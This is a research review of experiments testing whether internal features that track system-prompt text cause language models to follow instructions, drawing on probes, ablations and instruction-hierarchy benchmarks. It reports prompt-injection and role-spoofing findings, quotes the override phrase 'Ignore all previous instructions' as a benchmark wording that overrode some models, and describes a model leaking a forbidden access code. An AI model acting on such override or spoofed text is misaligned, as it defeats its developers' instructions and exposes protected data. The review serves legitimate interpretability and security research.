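# Do features that track system-prompt text cause language models to follow instructions?

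## System prompts, internal features and what a causal claim requires

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set how a language model should behave, such as which language to use, what character to play, or which requests to turn down. Models follow these prompts often but far from always. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some property of the text or of the coming answer. Researchers who study how models work internally have found features that respond to system prompts. Finding such a feature doesn't establish that the model uses it to follow the instruction, because the feature may only respond to the presence of the text.

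Suppose a system prompt says only "Answer in English." A user asks in French for the capital of Australia, a feature becomes active on the words of the system prompt, and the model replies in English that the capital is Canberra. The feature may have carried the instruction through to the answer. But the system prompt is itself in English, so the feature may respond to any English text and be just as active on an English recipe. Or the feature may track the instruction, but the model may answer in English for another reason, such as having been trained mostly on English text. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the feature or the prompt and seeing what happens to the answer, because observing the feature more closely is not enough.

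### One stream of tokens

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation) and predicts the next token from it. A chat template, a fixed format with its own special tokens, turns the list of messages into this sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) goes through the code of a common template. For the case above, that template produces a marker that opens a message, the word "system", a line break, "Answer in English." and a marker that closes the message; then the opening marker, the word "user", a line break, the question in French and the closing marker; then the opening marker, the word "assistant" and a line break. The sequence ends there, so the last message has an opening but no content. This cues the model to write the content, and generation ends when the model produces the closing marker.

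Role tags are the template tokens that mark a message as system, user, assistant or tool text. They are the only explicit sign of whether a sentence belongs to the developer or the user, though position and wording may give hints. Different model families use different tags. After pretraining, the first stage of training on bulk text, a model has learned only a few special tokens, such as those for the beginning and end of a text. It learns the role tags later, from example conversations. Lambert explains that at this later stage developers usually compute the training error on the assistant's replies, not the prompt. Such training shapes how the model handles system text only through the replies that follow it.

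In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the whole input, including the model's own earlier reasoning, as one continuous stream. They define a token's role by the tags that enclose it. Because this definition concerns the input, researchers have to measure whether the model's activations reflect the same boundaries.

A message's role matters most when instructions conflict. Under the instruction hierarchy, an instruction from a more trusted source, such as the system prompt, overrides a conflicting one from a less trusted source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this rule at OpenAI, ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above third-party content such as web pages. Authority still depends on role tags. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026)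 notes that special role tokens encode the five authority levels in the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. If the French-speaking user also demands an answer in French, a model that obeys the hierarchy has to identify which of the two instructions came from the developer, and the wording may not show this.

### Reading a feature and changing it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads the vector and adds to it. This running total is the residual stream:

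h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention and m(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward network treats each position separately. The words "Answer in English" can therefore affect the answer only through attention, which carries information from the positions of the system prompt to the positions where the model writes.

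A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors. If v is a vector of length one in that direction, the dot product s = v · h measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it stands for. Their definition assumes that models use every feature, so it partly settles in advance whether models use what they register. The looser definition, which requires only that a feature correspond to a property, leaves that question open.

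Researchers find features mainly with two tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on labelled examples to read a property from an activation:

p = g(w · h + b)

The weights w and the offset b come from training, and g turns the result into a probability. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

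h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction in the dictionary and each z is its strength, which is zero for most directions on any one token. Researchers then have to infer what a direction represents from the texts that activate it most. The reconstruction is never exact, and edits to SAE features cannot change the part of h that the dictionary misses.

Changing a feature while the model runs is simpler. Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe's weights, an SAE, or the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Ablation removes a feature. Its simplest form, h′ = h − (v · h)v, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v. Other variants replace that part with an average value or remove a whole component of the network.

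An accurate probe shows that a classifier can read the information, though later layers of the model may never read it. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing, and that a probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the property of interest. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions such as steering and ablation to test them.

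### Role, content and outcome

A feature that responds to a system prompt may be a role signal, which tracks the role of a piece of text; a content signal, which tracks what the instruction or setting says (English, in the example); or an outcome signal, which tracks which of two conflicting instructions the answer will follow. These signals tend to vary together in everyday conversations, so a researcher can easily mistake one for another. To tell them apart, the researcher can change the conversation so that they no longer vary together. For instance, the researcher could start with the version of the example in which the system prompt asks for English, the user demands French, and the model answers in English.

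| Change to the conversation | Role signal on the English instruction | Content signal on that instruction | Outcome signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two instructions swap places, so that the user asks for English | Changes | Stays | May change |
| The system prompt asks for German, and the model complies | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| The user insists, and the model gives in and answers in French | Stays | Stays | Changes |

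Evidence about one signal doesn't establish much about the others, because a model can correctly represent the developer's sentence as system text and still do what the user wants instead. It can also represent "English" in full detail without representing who asked for it.

Text inside user tags usually also reads like something a user would write, so a probe trained on real conversations may detect style rather than role. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by wrapping identical passages of web text in each of five kinds of role tag, so that the classes differed only in their tags. However, a probe trained this way gives no information about the content of an instruction or whether the model will comply.

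*Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports probes for outcome signals at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The probes predicted which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow with an AUC above 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and performance levelled off near layer 10. This accuracy doesn't show whether the signal causes the answer, because a probe could predict equally well if some earlier computation produced both.

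The content of a system prompt can be present in a model's activations and still have little effect. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 models on 100 queries with and without 20 system prompts of five types. A linear probe could identify the type of prompt at every layer. They then compared each layer's activations with and without the prompt using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score between 0 and 1, and counted a layer as altered when the score fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts altered 50.3% of layers on average, safety prompts 7.3%, and near-empty prompts 4.9%. Usama and Chang conclude that the models detect safety instructions without deeply acting on them.

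The first half of that conclusion is solid, but the second goes further than the measurement supports. Their derivation shows that the similarity score falls only with the square of a change, so a small change barely lowers it. A small change may be enough for a safety instruction to work, since they cite earlier work that traced refusal to a single direction in activation space. A safety prompt that nudged the model along that direction could leave most layers above the 0.95 threshold and still determine whether the model refuses.

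### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The claim that a feature "causally supports" following a system prompt can mean that removing the feature reduces compliance (necessity), that adding it produces compliance (sufficiency), or that it affects compliance with system instructions but not with other instructions (specificity). Barez and colleagues give a score for each.

Suppose a model obeys the system prompt in 90 of 100 trials, but in only 45 after the feature is ablated. Compliance has halved, so the necessity score is 0.5. This score means little without a control, because any damage to a network may lower its performance. If removing a random direction of matched size also reduces compliance to 45, the drop is not evidence that this feature in particular matters. If compliance instead stays at 90 after the feature is ablated, the model may still have been using the feature, since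 it can hold the same information in several places or reach the answer by another route.

Sufficiency can be tested strictly or loosely. In the strict test, researchers replace everything outside the chosen feature with reference activations and check how much of the behaviour survives. This suits a large set of components better than a single direction, which is unlikely to produce a coherent sentence alone. In the loose test, used in steering experiments, researchers leave out the instruction to answer in English, add the feature, and check whether the model still answers in English. Success shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model relies on it when a system prompt is present, because a strong enough intervention may work through pathways that ordinary compliance does not use.

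Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on control behaviours. Suppose ablating a feature lowers compliance by 45 points when "Answer in English" is in the system message, and by the same amount when it is in the user message. If these are the only two behaviours compared, the specificity score is 0.5, which suggests that the feature supports instruction following in general. That would be a serious failure for a role signal, but it is roughly what one should expect from a content signal, since "English" means the same thing in either message. Such a feature can still be part of how the model follows the system prompt, though its effect has nothing to do with the prompt being a system prompt.

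Causal tests of language features can succeed without showing whether those features cause instruction following. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated the two most language-specific SAE features for a language, layer by layer, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Prediction suffered much more in the target language than in others. *LangFIR* (2026) found the same selective damage in Llama 3.1 8B for Polish and Chinese, on text that was not used to choose the features. These results are evidence that the features are necessary for modeling text in a particular language and that their effect is specific to that language. However, neither experiment included an instruction. A model without its Polish features would presumably fail at "Answer in Polish", but it could fail because it can no longer write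 Polish, even if it still understands the request.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, come closer to the opening case, though they used base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, and translation prompts instead of system prompts. In each trial they edited one vector, the residual stream at the prompt's last token in one layer. They either replaced it with the vector from a run that translated well in another translation direction or shifted it toward such a vector. In a 34-layer Gemma 3 model, edits around layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English. The donor vector did not have to come from the same sentence, since using an average over many runs also worked, as did adding one fixed direction. Across language pairs, these edits put 76 to 97% of outputs into English. When they repeated the experiment with SAE features they had checked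 by hand, English output stayed at its unedited level of 0 to 5%.

So one direction was sufficient, in the loose sense, and none of the tested sets of named features could replace it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) did shift the output towards a chosen language by amplifying SAE features. It intervened on the output of feed-forward networks, a different place in the model, so the two results need not conflict.

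Qian and Scherrer found the reverse pattern around layer 24. Fifty SAE directions captured 91 to 95% of the difference between closely related languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, yet editing such features did not switch the language. This null result is weaker than it looks, because even replacing the entire vector at that position switched the language in only 6 to 7% of cases, against 0 to 3% with no edit. The choice between the two languages may well depend on other token positions or on several layers at once, in which case the experiment was not a fair test of the features.

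Qian and Scherrer interpret the switch around layer 16 as a default towards English, which appears one layer before the content of the sentence begins to matter. If chat models share that default, "Answer in English" is a poor test instruction, because the model might have answered in English anyway and an ablation would then have little effect on compliance. "Answer in Khmer" is a better test because it conflicts with the default. With either instruction, experimenters should measure how much more often the model complies with the system prompt present than with it absent before they study features.

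## What changing an instruction's role, position and wording does to behaviour

A role signal can explain only behaviour that depends on role. If a model follows "Answer in Khmer" equally often whether it is in the system message or the user message, the model has no system-specific behaviour to explain for that instruction. Researchers can measure the effects of role, position and wording without looking inside the model. They move an instruction to another role or position, or reword it, and count how often the model follows it.

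Conflicts between instructions are the most sensitive tests, because a model given only one instruction usually follows it wherever it appears. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as at least 10 sentences against fewer than 5. They put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task, and tested every pair both ways round. Six models, all since superseded, obeyed a single constraint 75 to 91% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, they obeyed the system constraint in only 10 to 46% of replies, averaged over several ways of writing the prompt. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o's rate of obeying the system constraint from 47% to 64% on simple prompts, but left the rate for the weakest model, Qwen-7B, at about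 12%.

Geng and colleagues published these main results in February 2025, and the later version adds a comparison with social cues. For this comparison, a single user message contained both constraints and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. Among replies that satisfied exactly one constraint, GPT-4o-mini followed the CEO 70% of the time, *Nature* 73% and the majority 78%, but the system message only 47.5%. Qwen-7B followed the system message 14% of the time and the social cues 54 to 66%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed them 24% and 32 to 62% of the time. Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies learned in pretraining influence these models more than the system and user roles do.

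A cue with no effect should score about 50%, because the experiment attached each cue to each constraint in turn. By that measure, expert consensus influenced all three models, the CEO cue barely affected Qwen-7B, and Claude followed the intern's constraint more often than the CEO's. The system role's low scores may also be due to message order. The system message always came first, so a tendency to follow the latest instruction would produce low scores even if role tags had no influence.

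### A baseline for the system role

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark with a built-in baseline and 41 pairs of opposed constraints on language, formatting, word choice, tone, syntax and content. One pair sets valid JSON against plain English, another sets past tense against present, and a third sets opening with "Hello" against opening with "Greetings". A fixed program, called a verifier, checks each reply, so no language model acts as judge. The team compared the verifiers' labels with the replies and revised 19 of the 41 programs as a result.

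They ran eight models under four conditions:

- **A:** the constraint is in the system message and the user's message holds only the task.
- **B:** the constraint is in the user's message with the task, and there is no system prompt.
- **C:** the system message holds one constraint and the user's message holds the opposite one.
- **D:** both constraints are in the same user message.

The experiment tested every pair in both directions on 50 tasks. Condition C also combined each of five wordings of the system instruction with each of five wordings of the user's, which brought the total to 114,800 prompts per model. Compliance in conditions A and B was at least 0.94 for every model, so difficulty with the constraints themselves cannot explain the results when the two instructions conflicted. In those trials, the system compliance rate, which is the share of trials in which the answer follows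 the system instruction and not the user's, ranged from 0.10 to 0.96.

To find out how much of this is due to the system role, Balp-Straffon and colleagues define the System Authority Delta (SAD):

SAD = SCR(C) − D(first)

SAD is SCR(C) minus D(first). SCR(C) is the system compliance rate in condition C with plain wording, and D(first) is the rate at which the model follows the first of the same two instructions when both come from the user (condition D). Suppose a model follows the system instruction in 60 of 100 conflicts, so its SCR(C) is 0.60. Its SAD still depends on D(first). If D(first) is 0.40, the SAD is +0.20, and putting the instruction in the system message raises compliance by 20 percentage points. If D(first) is 0.60, the SAD is zero, and the model would have complied just as often without a system role. If D(first) is 0.85, the SAD is −0.25, and the system role makes the model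 less likely to follow the instruction.

| Model | System Authority Delta | Conflict replies that comment on the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues classify three models as respecting the hierarchy, two as unaffected by the system message, and three as "anti-hierarchy", meaning that they follow an instruction less often when it comes from the system. Gemma-4-31B shows the clearest system-specific behaviour. Its SAD of +0.45 means that it followed the first instruction at most 55% of the time when both came from the user, since a compliance rate cannot exceed 100%. At the other end, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system in only 10%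 of all conflict trials. If its rate with plain wording was similar, it followed the first of two user instructions about 39% of the time.

Gemma-3-27B happens to provide a check on the SAD measure. Its chat template has no separate system role and puts system text in the user's turn, so conditions C and D are nearly the same input and SAD should be close to zero, which it is. A search for a system-role feature in this model would have no role tag to start from. Gemma-4-E2B has a similar SAD, but larger Gemma-4 models do respond to the system message, so its near-zero score may be due to its size or training.

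Wording also affected the models differently. When the user's instruction began "Ignore all previous instructions", system compliance fell to 0.02 or less in both Llama models, but Gemma-4-31B's stayed high under every combination of wordings. Adding a statement to the system prompt that it was locked and above any user input raised gpt-oss-20b's system compliance by 0.27 and hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B's. Because condition D used only the plain sentences, these results don't show whether such a claim of authority would be as effective in the user's message.

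### Separating the role from the position

Unlike condition C, condition D has no system role and puts both instructions in one message. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured the separate effect of putting instructions in one message. Its benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the same field names. Code checks which instruction each reply followed. The study tested 14 open-weight models from three families (Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss). The Qwen models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 26 configurations. Except where stated, the percentages below leave out replies that followed none of the instructions.

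In one test, a user's request conflicted with a saved note, and both had the user role throughout. The model followed the first line 72 to 95% of the time when the two lines shared a message with the task, but only 23 to 63% of the time when each had its own message. This rate fell in every configuration, by 20 to 61 points.

An instruction that moves from condition D to condition C loses the advantage of being first in a shared message, but it would also lose that advantage if it moved to a second user message. The negative SAD scores of −0.15 to −0.29 may therefore be due largely to the message boundary and only slightly to the system role. This remains a conjecture for the three anti-hierarchy models, because Laddha and colleagues tested no Llama models and only Qwen models newer than Qwen2.5. The positive scores are more secure, because a boundary effect of this kind would have lowered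 them.

A second test kept the boundary in place and changed only the role and the order. An operator's policy line, under a label naming its source, went either into a real system message or, with the same words and label, into a user message. It came either before or after the line that opposed it. The results for three of the Qwen 3 configurations show how often the policy won:

| Model | System message, first | User message, first | System message, last | User message, last |
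|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning off | 10% | 47% | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 10% | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 22% | 27% | 64% | 63% |

With the policy in the real system role, every Qwen 3 configuration followed it over the competing instruction more often when it came last than when it came first, by 20 to 48 points. When the policy came first, the models followed it less often in the real system role than in labelled user text, by 5 to 38 points. The standard layout, with the system prompt first and in the system role, was the least effective of the four in these models.

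The gpt-oss models behaved differently. Their developer message, the equivalent of a system prompt, won 88% of conflicts when it was sent last, compared with 54 to 63% for the same labelled text in a user message. Moving the labelled user text to the end did not help it, so the late position worked only in combination with the role. This fits OpenAI's training of gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. But the model families also differ in chat format and in the software that ran them, so the comparison can't establish that training caused the difference. Gpt-oss also often takes no action at all. Laddha and colleagues tested a policy placed first against later lines, and counting inaction as a loss lowered the policy's success rate from 76% to 51% on the larger gpt-oss model and from 63% to 35% on the smaller one.

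The effect of the system role also depends on the type of task. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, the real system role lowered the policy's success by 6 to 49 points in all 26 configurations, including those on gpt-oss. But all three chat formats also put the descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer turn. The real system message therefore sat next to those descriptions, while the labelled user text came after them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of position relative to the tool descriptions. In formatting tasks, which need no tools, no configuration showed a reliable loss. The role changed success by −4 to +3 points on Qwen 3 and raised it by 11 to 14 points on gpt-oss. Many of the constraints in the 41-pair benchmark are also about formatting, so this result supports the idea that Qwen2.5-7B's negative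 SAD comes from the message boundary.

Many of these models can rank instructions when the ranking is written out. In another experiment, the system message said that lower priority numbers win, and each instruction carried a number. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning on, followed the rule in 98.5% of replies that followed one of the two instructions, and in 87% of all usable replies. When a policy placed first in its system message conflicted with later lines, the same model followed the policy only 35% of the time. It seems able to apply an explicit order of authority but much less likely to infer one from role tags. But most of the instructions in these experiments are a single line. When Laddha and colleagues embedded them in realistic prompts, gpt-oss's compliance with the first-placed policy fell by a further 15 to 30 points.

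Role can affect compliance even when instructions don't conflict, if the task is hard enough. Conditions A and B of the 41-pair benchmark could hardly show this, since compliance was near its maximum in both. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, placing the same block of rules in either the system prompt or the user's turn. With 80 or more rules, no model followed all of them. At 160, putting the rules in the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. If features that track the system role cause these differences, the direction of their effect varies between models.

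### Identical text under different roles

The largest effects of role in this literature concern a model's treatment of its own reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim byte for byte in a user message, a tool response or a system message that presented it as a stored memory. They measured how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each, repeating the claim in at least one of these other roles produced a statistically significant increase, ranging from 23 to 93 points.

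Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tested how much repetition contributed. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points on Qwen2.5-72B. When they built up the wrapper around the copy in steps, the same model flagged the error in 17% of cases with no second copy, 33% with the copy in bare brackets, 40% with a neutral pair of tags, and 70% with a system message and a "memory" tag. Chen and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to the system role. However, some of that gain must come from the word "memory", because a nonsense word in the same role was less effective.

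These results are good evidence that changing a text's role can change behaviour even when the text stays the same, but weaker evidence of anything specific to the system role. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B gained more from the system message than from a plain user message (87 points against 60), but on logic puzzles it gained more from the user message (93 against 77). Whether the text is presented as the model's own reasoning or as someone else's seems to matter most here. The behaviour is also narrow, since the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and relabelling had little effect on final accuracy. Wording could also undo the protection an outside role gave. Qwen2.5-72B normally adopted a wrong claim from the memory message in 3% of cases, but one sentence telling it to treat the memory as true raised this to 70%.

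### Where compliance breaks down

A model may follow the user's instruction over a conflicting system instruction for several reasons, which the answer alone can't distinguish. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide compliance into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving the conflict between them in favour of the more trusted source, and realising that decision in the answer. To find the first stage that failed, they gave an evaluator model the conflicting messages, the correct priority, the answer and the reasoning trace, which is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. Identification failed if the model omits or misstates the system instruction in the trace. Resolution failed if it includes the instruction but gives priority to the user. Realisation failed if it reaches the right decision in the trace but violates it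 in the answer.

One study varied the distance between the instructions by inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. On formatting and similar rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed to resolve the conflict when the two instructions were close together, and increasingly failed to identify the system instruction as the distance grew. On safety rules, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were realisation failures. In one, the system prompt forbade any mention of a secret access code and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model noted in its trace that the code must not appear, but included it in the pseudocode.

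In a separate test, the system prompt included the line "Only respond in English", and the final user message asked Gemma-4-31B to rewrite its previous response in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of trials with one inserted exchange and in none with eight. Gemma-4-31B has the highest SAD in the 41-pair benchmark, which used single-turn conversations, so strong system authority in a single turn can disappear over a longer conversation.

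Yet when Kariyappa and Suh added a message asking whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, the model detected the conflict with near-perfect accuracy at every length. It was almost as reliable at recognising that its own answer had broken the rule. The system instruction was evidently still available to the model after eight exchanges. But the model may not have noticed the conflict while it was writing in French, because the added question may have prompted it to look for one. The question's wording also favoured a positive answer, since it displayed "true" as the reply and allowed "false" only if the request was compatible with every instruction. Because every trial contained a conflict, a model that tended to report conflicts would score well. Kariyappa and Suh did test their monitors, which use similar questions, on compatible requests and found a negligible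 effect on the usefulness of the answers.

Other experiments also show that a model can detect a conflict between instructions without favouring the system prompt. Gemma-3-27B commented on the conflict in a third of its replies to the 41-pair benchmark but had almost no system advantage, while Gemma-4-31B rarely commented and had the largest advantage. In the study by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of replies and followed the user in under 1% of those. Llama-70B mentioned it in 20%, and in those replies it followed the user more often than the system.

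Kariyappa and Suh caution that a reasoning trace is not "an infallible record of latent computation". Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which the reasoning a model wrote down diverged from the computation behind its answer. The label "realisation failure" depends most on the trace, because it is correct only if the model made the decision it wrote down and then failed to carry it out. The written decision may have had little to do with how the model produced the answer. A model can also use an instruction without mentioning it, so an omission from the trace is equally ambiguous.

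### When a change of role leaves the answer unchanged

On formatting tasks, Qwen 3 gave nearly the same results whether a policy was in a real system message or in a labelled user message. The model may not represent the difference in role, or it may represent the role accurately but not use it when choosing between instructions. Both would produce the same answers, so further rewording or reordering of the prompt would not distinguish them.

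Ye and colleagues favour the first explanation for the many cases in which swapping system and user tags changes nothing. In their role-confusion study, text near the start of the input had high Systemness largely regardless of its tag. Systemness is the probability that a role probe gives to a token being represented as system text. The second explanation has some indirect support. Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations which instruction the model would follow, although it almost never followed the system prompt. This support is indirect because they predicted the outcome rather than each instruction's role.

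A model's behaviour can also depend on an instruction's role when the average barely changes. For a policy sent first on gpt-oss, the developer role changed the average across all tasks by only 1 to 4 points, but it added 11 to 26 points in formatting, ordering and refusal tasks and subtracted 11 to 14 in tool and file-writing tasks. Someone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that gpt-oss had almost no role-dependent behaviour for a feature to explain.

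## Probes that read which role the model assigns to text

A model may represent an instruction differently depending on which message holds it, even if its answer stays the same. Ye and colleagues built role probes to check this. These linear probes take the activation at one token and estimate the probability that the model represents that token as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool text.

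### Training a probe on tags alone

In ordinary chat logs, style predicts a message's role about as well as its tags do, so Ye and colleagues trained their probes on text that was the same for every role:

1. They sampled 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two collections of general pretraining text, which is not chat data.
2. They wrapped each passage in five kinds of role tag. This gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens, for each model.
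3. They ran the model on every sequence and kept only the activations at the tokens of the passage. They dropped the tag tokens, so the probe could only learn how a tag changes the representation of the text inside it.
4. At each layer they fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which gives each role r its own weights and offset:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

The sum runs over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. Systemness is the probability for the system role. Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and CoTness (from "chain of thought", the model's reasoning) are the probabilities for the other four. Ye and colleagues mostly report results for the middle layers.

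In some templates, the assistant's message contains reasoning before the reply, so the reply starts later in the sequence than a user message would. To control for position separately, Ye and colleagues filled the reasoning block with random text of varying length and put matching filler in front of the other roles' tags.

To be accepted, a probe had to be accurate on held-out passages and also identify roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data. One check used a correctly tagged conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's messages 74% Userness and the replies 96% Assistantness. The probes transfer to real conversations, but this check can't show whether they respond to style or to tags, because both indicate the same role when the tags are correct.

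Ye and colleagues then deleted every tag from the conversation. The scores hardly changed, at about 83% for the reasoning, 75% for the user's messages and 92% for the replies, whereas a probe that responded only to tags should have failed.

### Style against tags

Wrapping the whole conversation in user tags made the reasoning's style conflict with its tags, but the reasoning still scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. Ye and colleagues repeated this kind of test on four models with 200 real conversations, wrapping everything in tool tags. Each model wrote its own replies so that the assistant text was in that model's usual style. The table shows the scores for the user-written text.

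| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points, and the pattern held across layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode "tagged as user text" and "sounds like user text" as one feature that depends more on style than on the tag.

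The scores don't quite establish that there is only one feature. If a tag adds a vector t to the activation and style adds a vector s, the probe's score for a role depends on w · t + w · s, where w is the probe's weight vector for that role. Every training passage appears under all five tags, so differences in style cancel out and training never pushes w · s towards zero. Text in a user's style could therefore raise Userness because s overlaps with w, even if the model keeps the two signals separate and later layers can distinguish them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they describe the features as the same "up to overlapping linear projections".

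A more direct method is to ask the model which role it assigns to text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) quoted a few words from a conversation and asked models whether the message containing them was a tool result. Qwen3.5-27B was right every time on ordinary conversations and wrong every time when a message's content suggested a different role from its tags. For this model, the answers are consistent with the role-probe results.

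The dominance of style in four open-weight models does not extend to all models. Content hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, although imitation message markers did, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content than by markers. Edelman and colleagues conclude that models combine cues from content and structure in different proportions, but they warn that the results depend on how the question is worded.

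Edelman and colleagues also trained their own role probes on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They used whole conversations filled with random tokens instead of single passages of web text, and trained the probes only to separate tool text from user and assistant text. These probes caught more than 99% of the tool results that had misled the model into acting on them, with no false alarms on harmless ones. Even the best of more than 100 versions made by the single-passage method did significantly worse.

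In a further test, the misleading text also included instructions for answering questions about where it came from. When asked, Gemma attributed all of that text to the tool, but the probe still flagged every case. A probe can evidently detect a role signal that the model's statements don't reveal. But a probe's readings depend heavily on its training data, so exact percentages from the single-passage probes deserve some caution. The same caution applies to Systemness, which the newer probes can't check because they have no class for system text.

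### Systemness and position

Position competes with the tag as a cue for system text. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed all the tags, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. Untagged text at the start scored nearly 100% Systemness, and the score fell almost steadily with each later position. The tagged system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it, although Systemness should have jumped there if the model relied on tags.

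Ye and colleagues cite this as evidence that models often fail to detect when system and user tags are swapped. They connect it with earlier work in which models learned during fine-tuning to treat closeness to the start of the text as a sign of the system role.

The test with the prompt at token 100 is the more informative half of the result because the prompt's tag conflicts with its position. Untagged text at the start has no tag to contradict its position, and treating the opening words as system text is a sensible default because a system message normally comes first. However, the prompt at token 100 is an unusual input, since it is one fixed text in the middle of a shuffled conversation that has no other tags.

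The probe's validation suggests that position does not fully explain the failure in the insertion test. To be accurate on held-out passages of 1,024 tokens, the probe must detect system-tagged text well beyond token 100, at least when the text is neutral. The surrounding conversation or the wording of the prompt may also have contributed to the failure.

The probe also has no class for the developer message, where developers using gpt-oss put their own instructions. The system message holds OpenAI's standard text. Yet in tests by Laddha and colleagues, when the developer message came last, the model followed it in far more conflicts than it followed the same labelled text in a user message. If authority depended on Systemness, and Systemness on being early, the late developer message should have had little advantage. Either the developer role works through a different signal or the model's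 choice depends on more than Systemness. Ye and colleagues tested position only on this model and note that system-prompt training varies greatly between models.

### Predicting which instruction the model follows

Role scores carry some information about compliance. Ye and colleagues built 160 conflicts between system and user instructions from Geng and colleagues' prompts. They recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations before it began to answer and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether it would follow the user's instruction. The ratio of Systemness to Userness gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for token count, 0.60 for the average size of the activations, and 0.52 with shuffled labels.

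An AUC of 0.74 means that the ratio correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of conflicts, one the user won and one the user lost, about three times in four. With only 160 cases, sampling error alone would be roughly ±0.08 if the two outcomes were evenly split, and larger if they were not.

The baselines also don't account for the most obvious alternative explanation, the content of the instructions. The prompts come from only six pairs of constraints, and a model may follow one constraint in a pair more readily, whoever gives it. If the wording of the constraints also shifts the role scores, the ratio could predict which constraint the model follows even if role has no effect. Comparing cases within each pair of constraints would test this.

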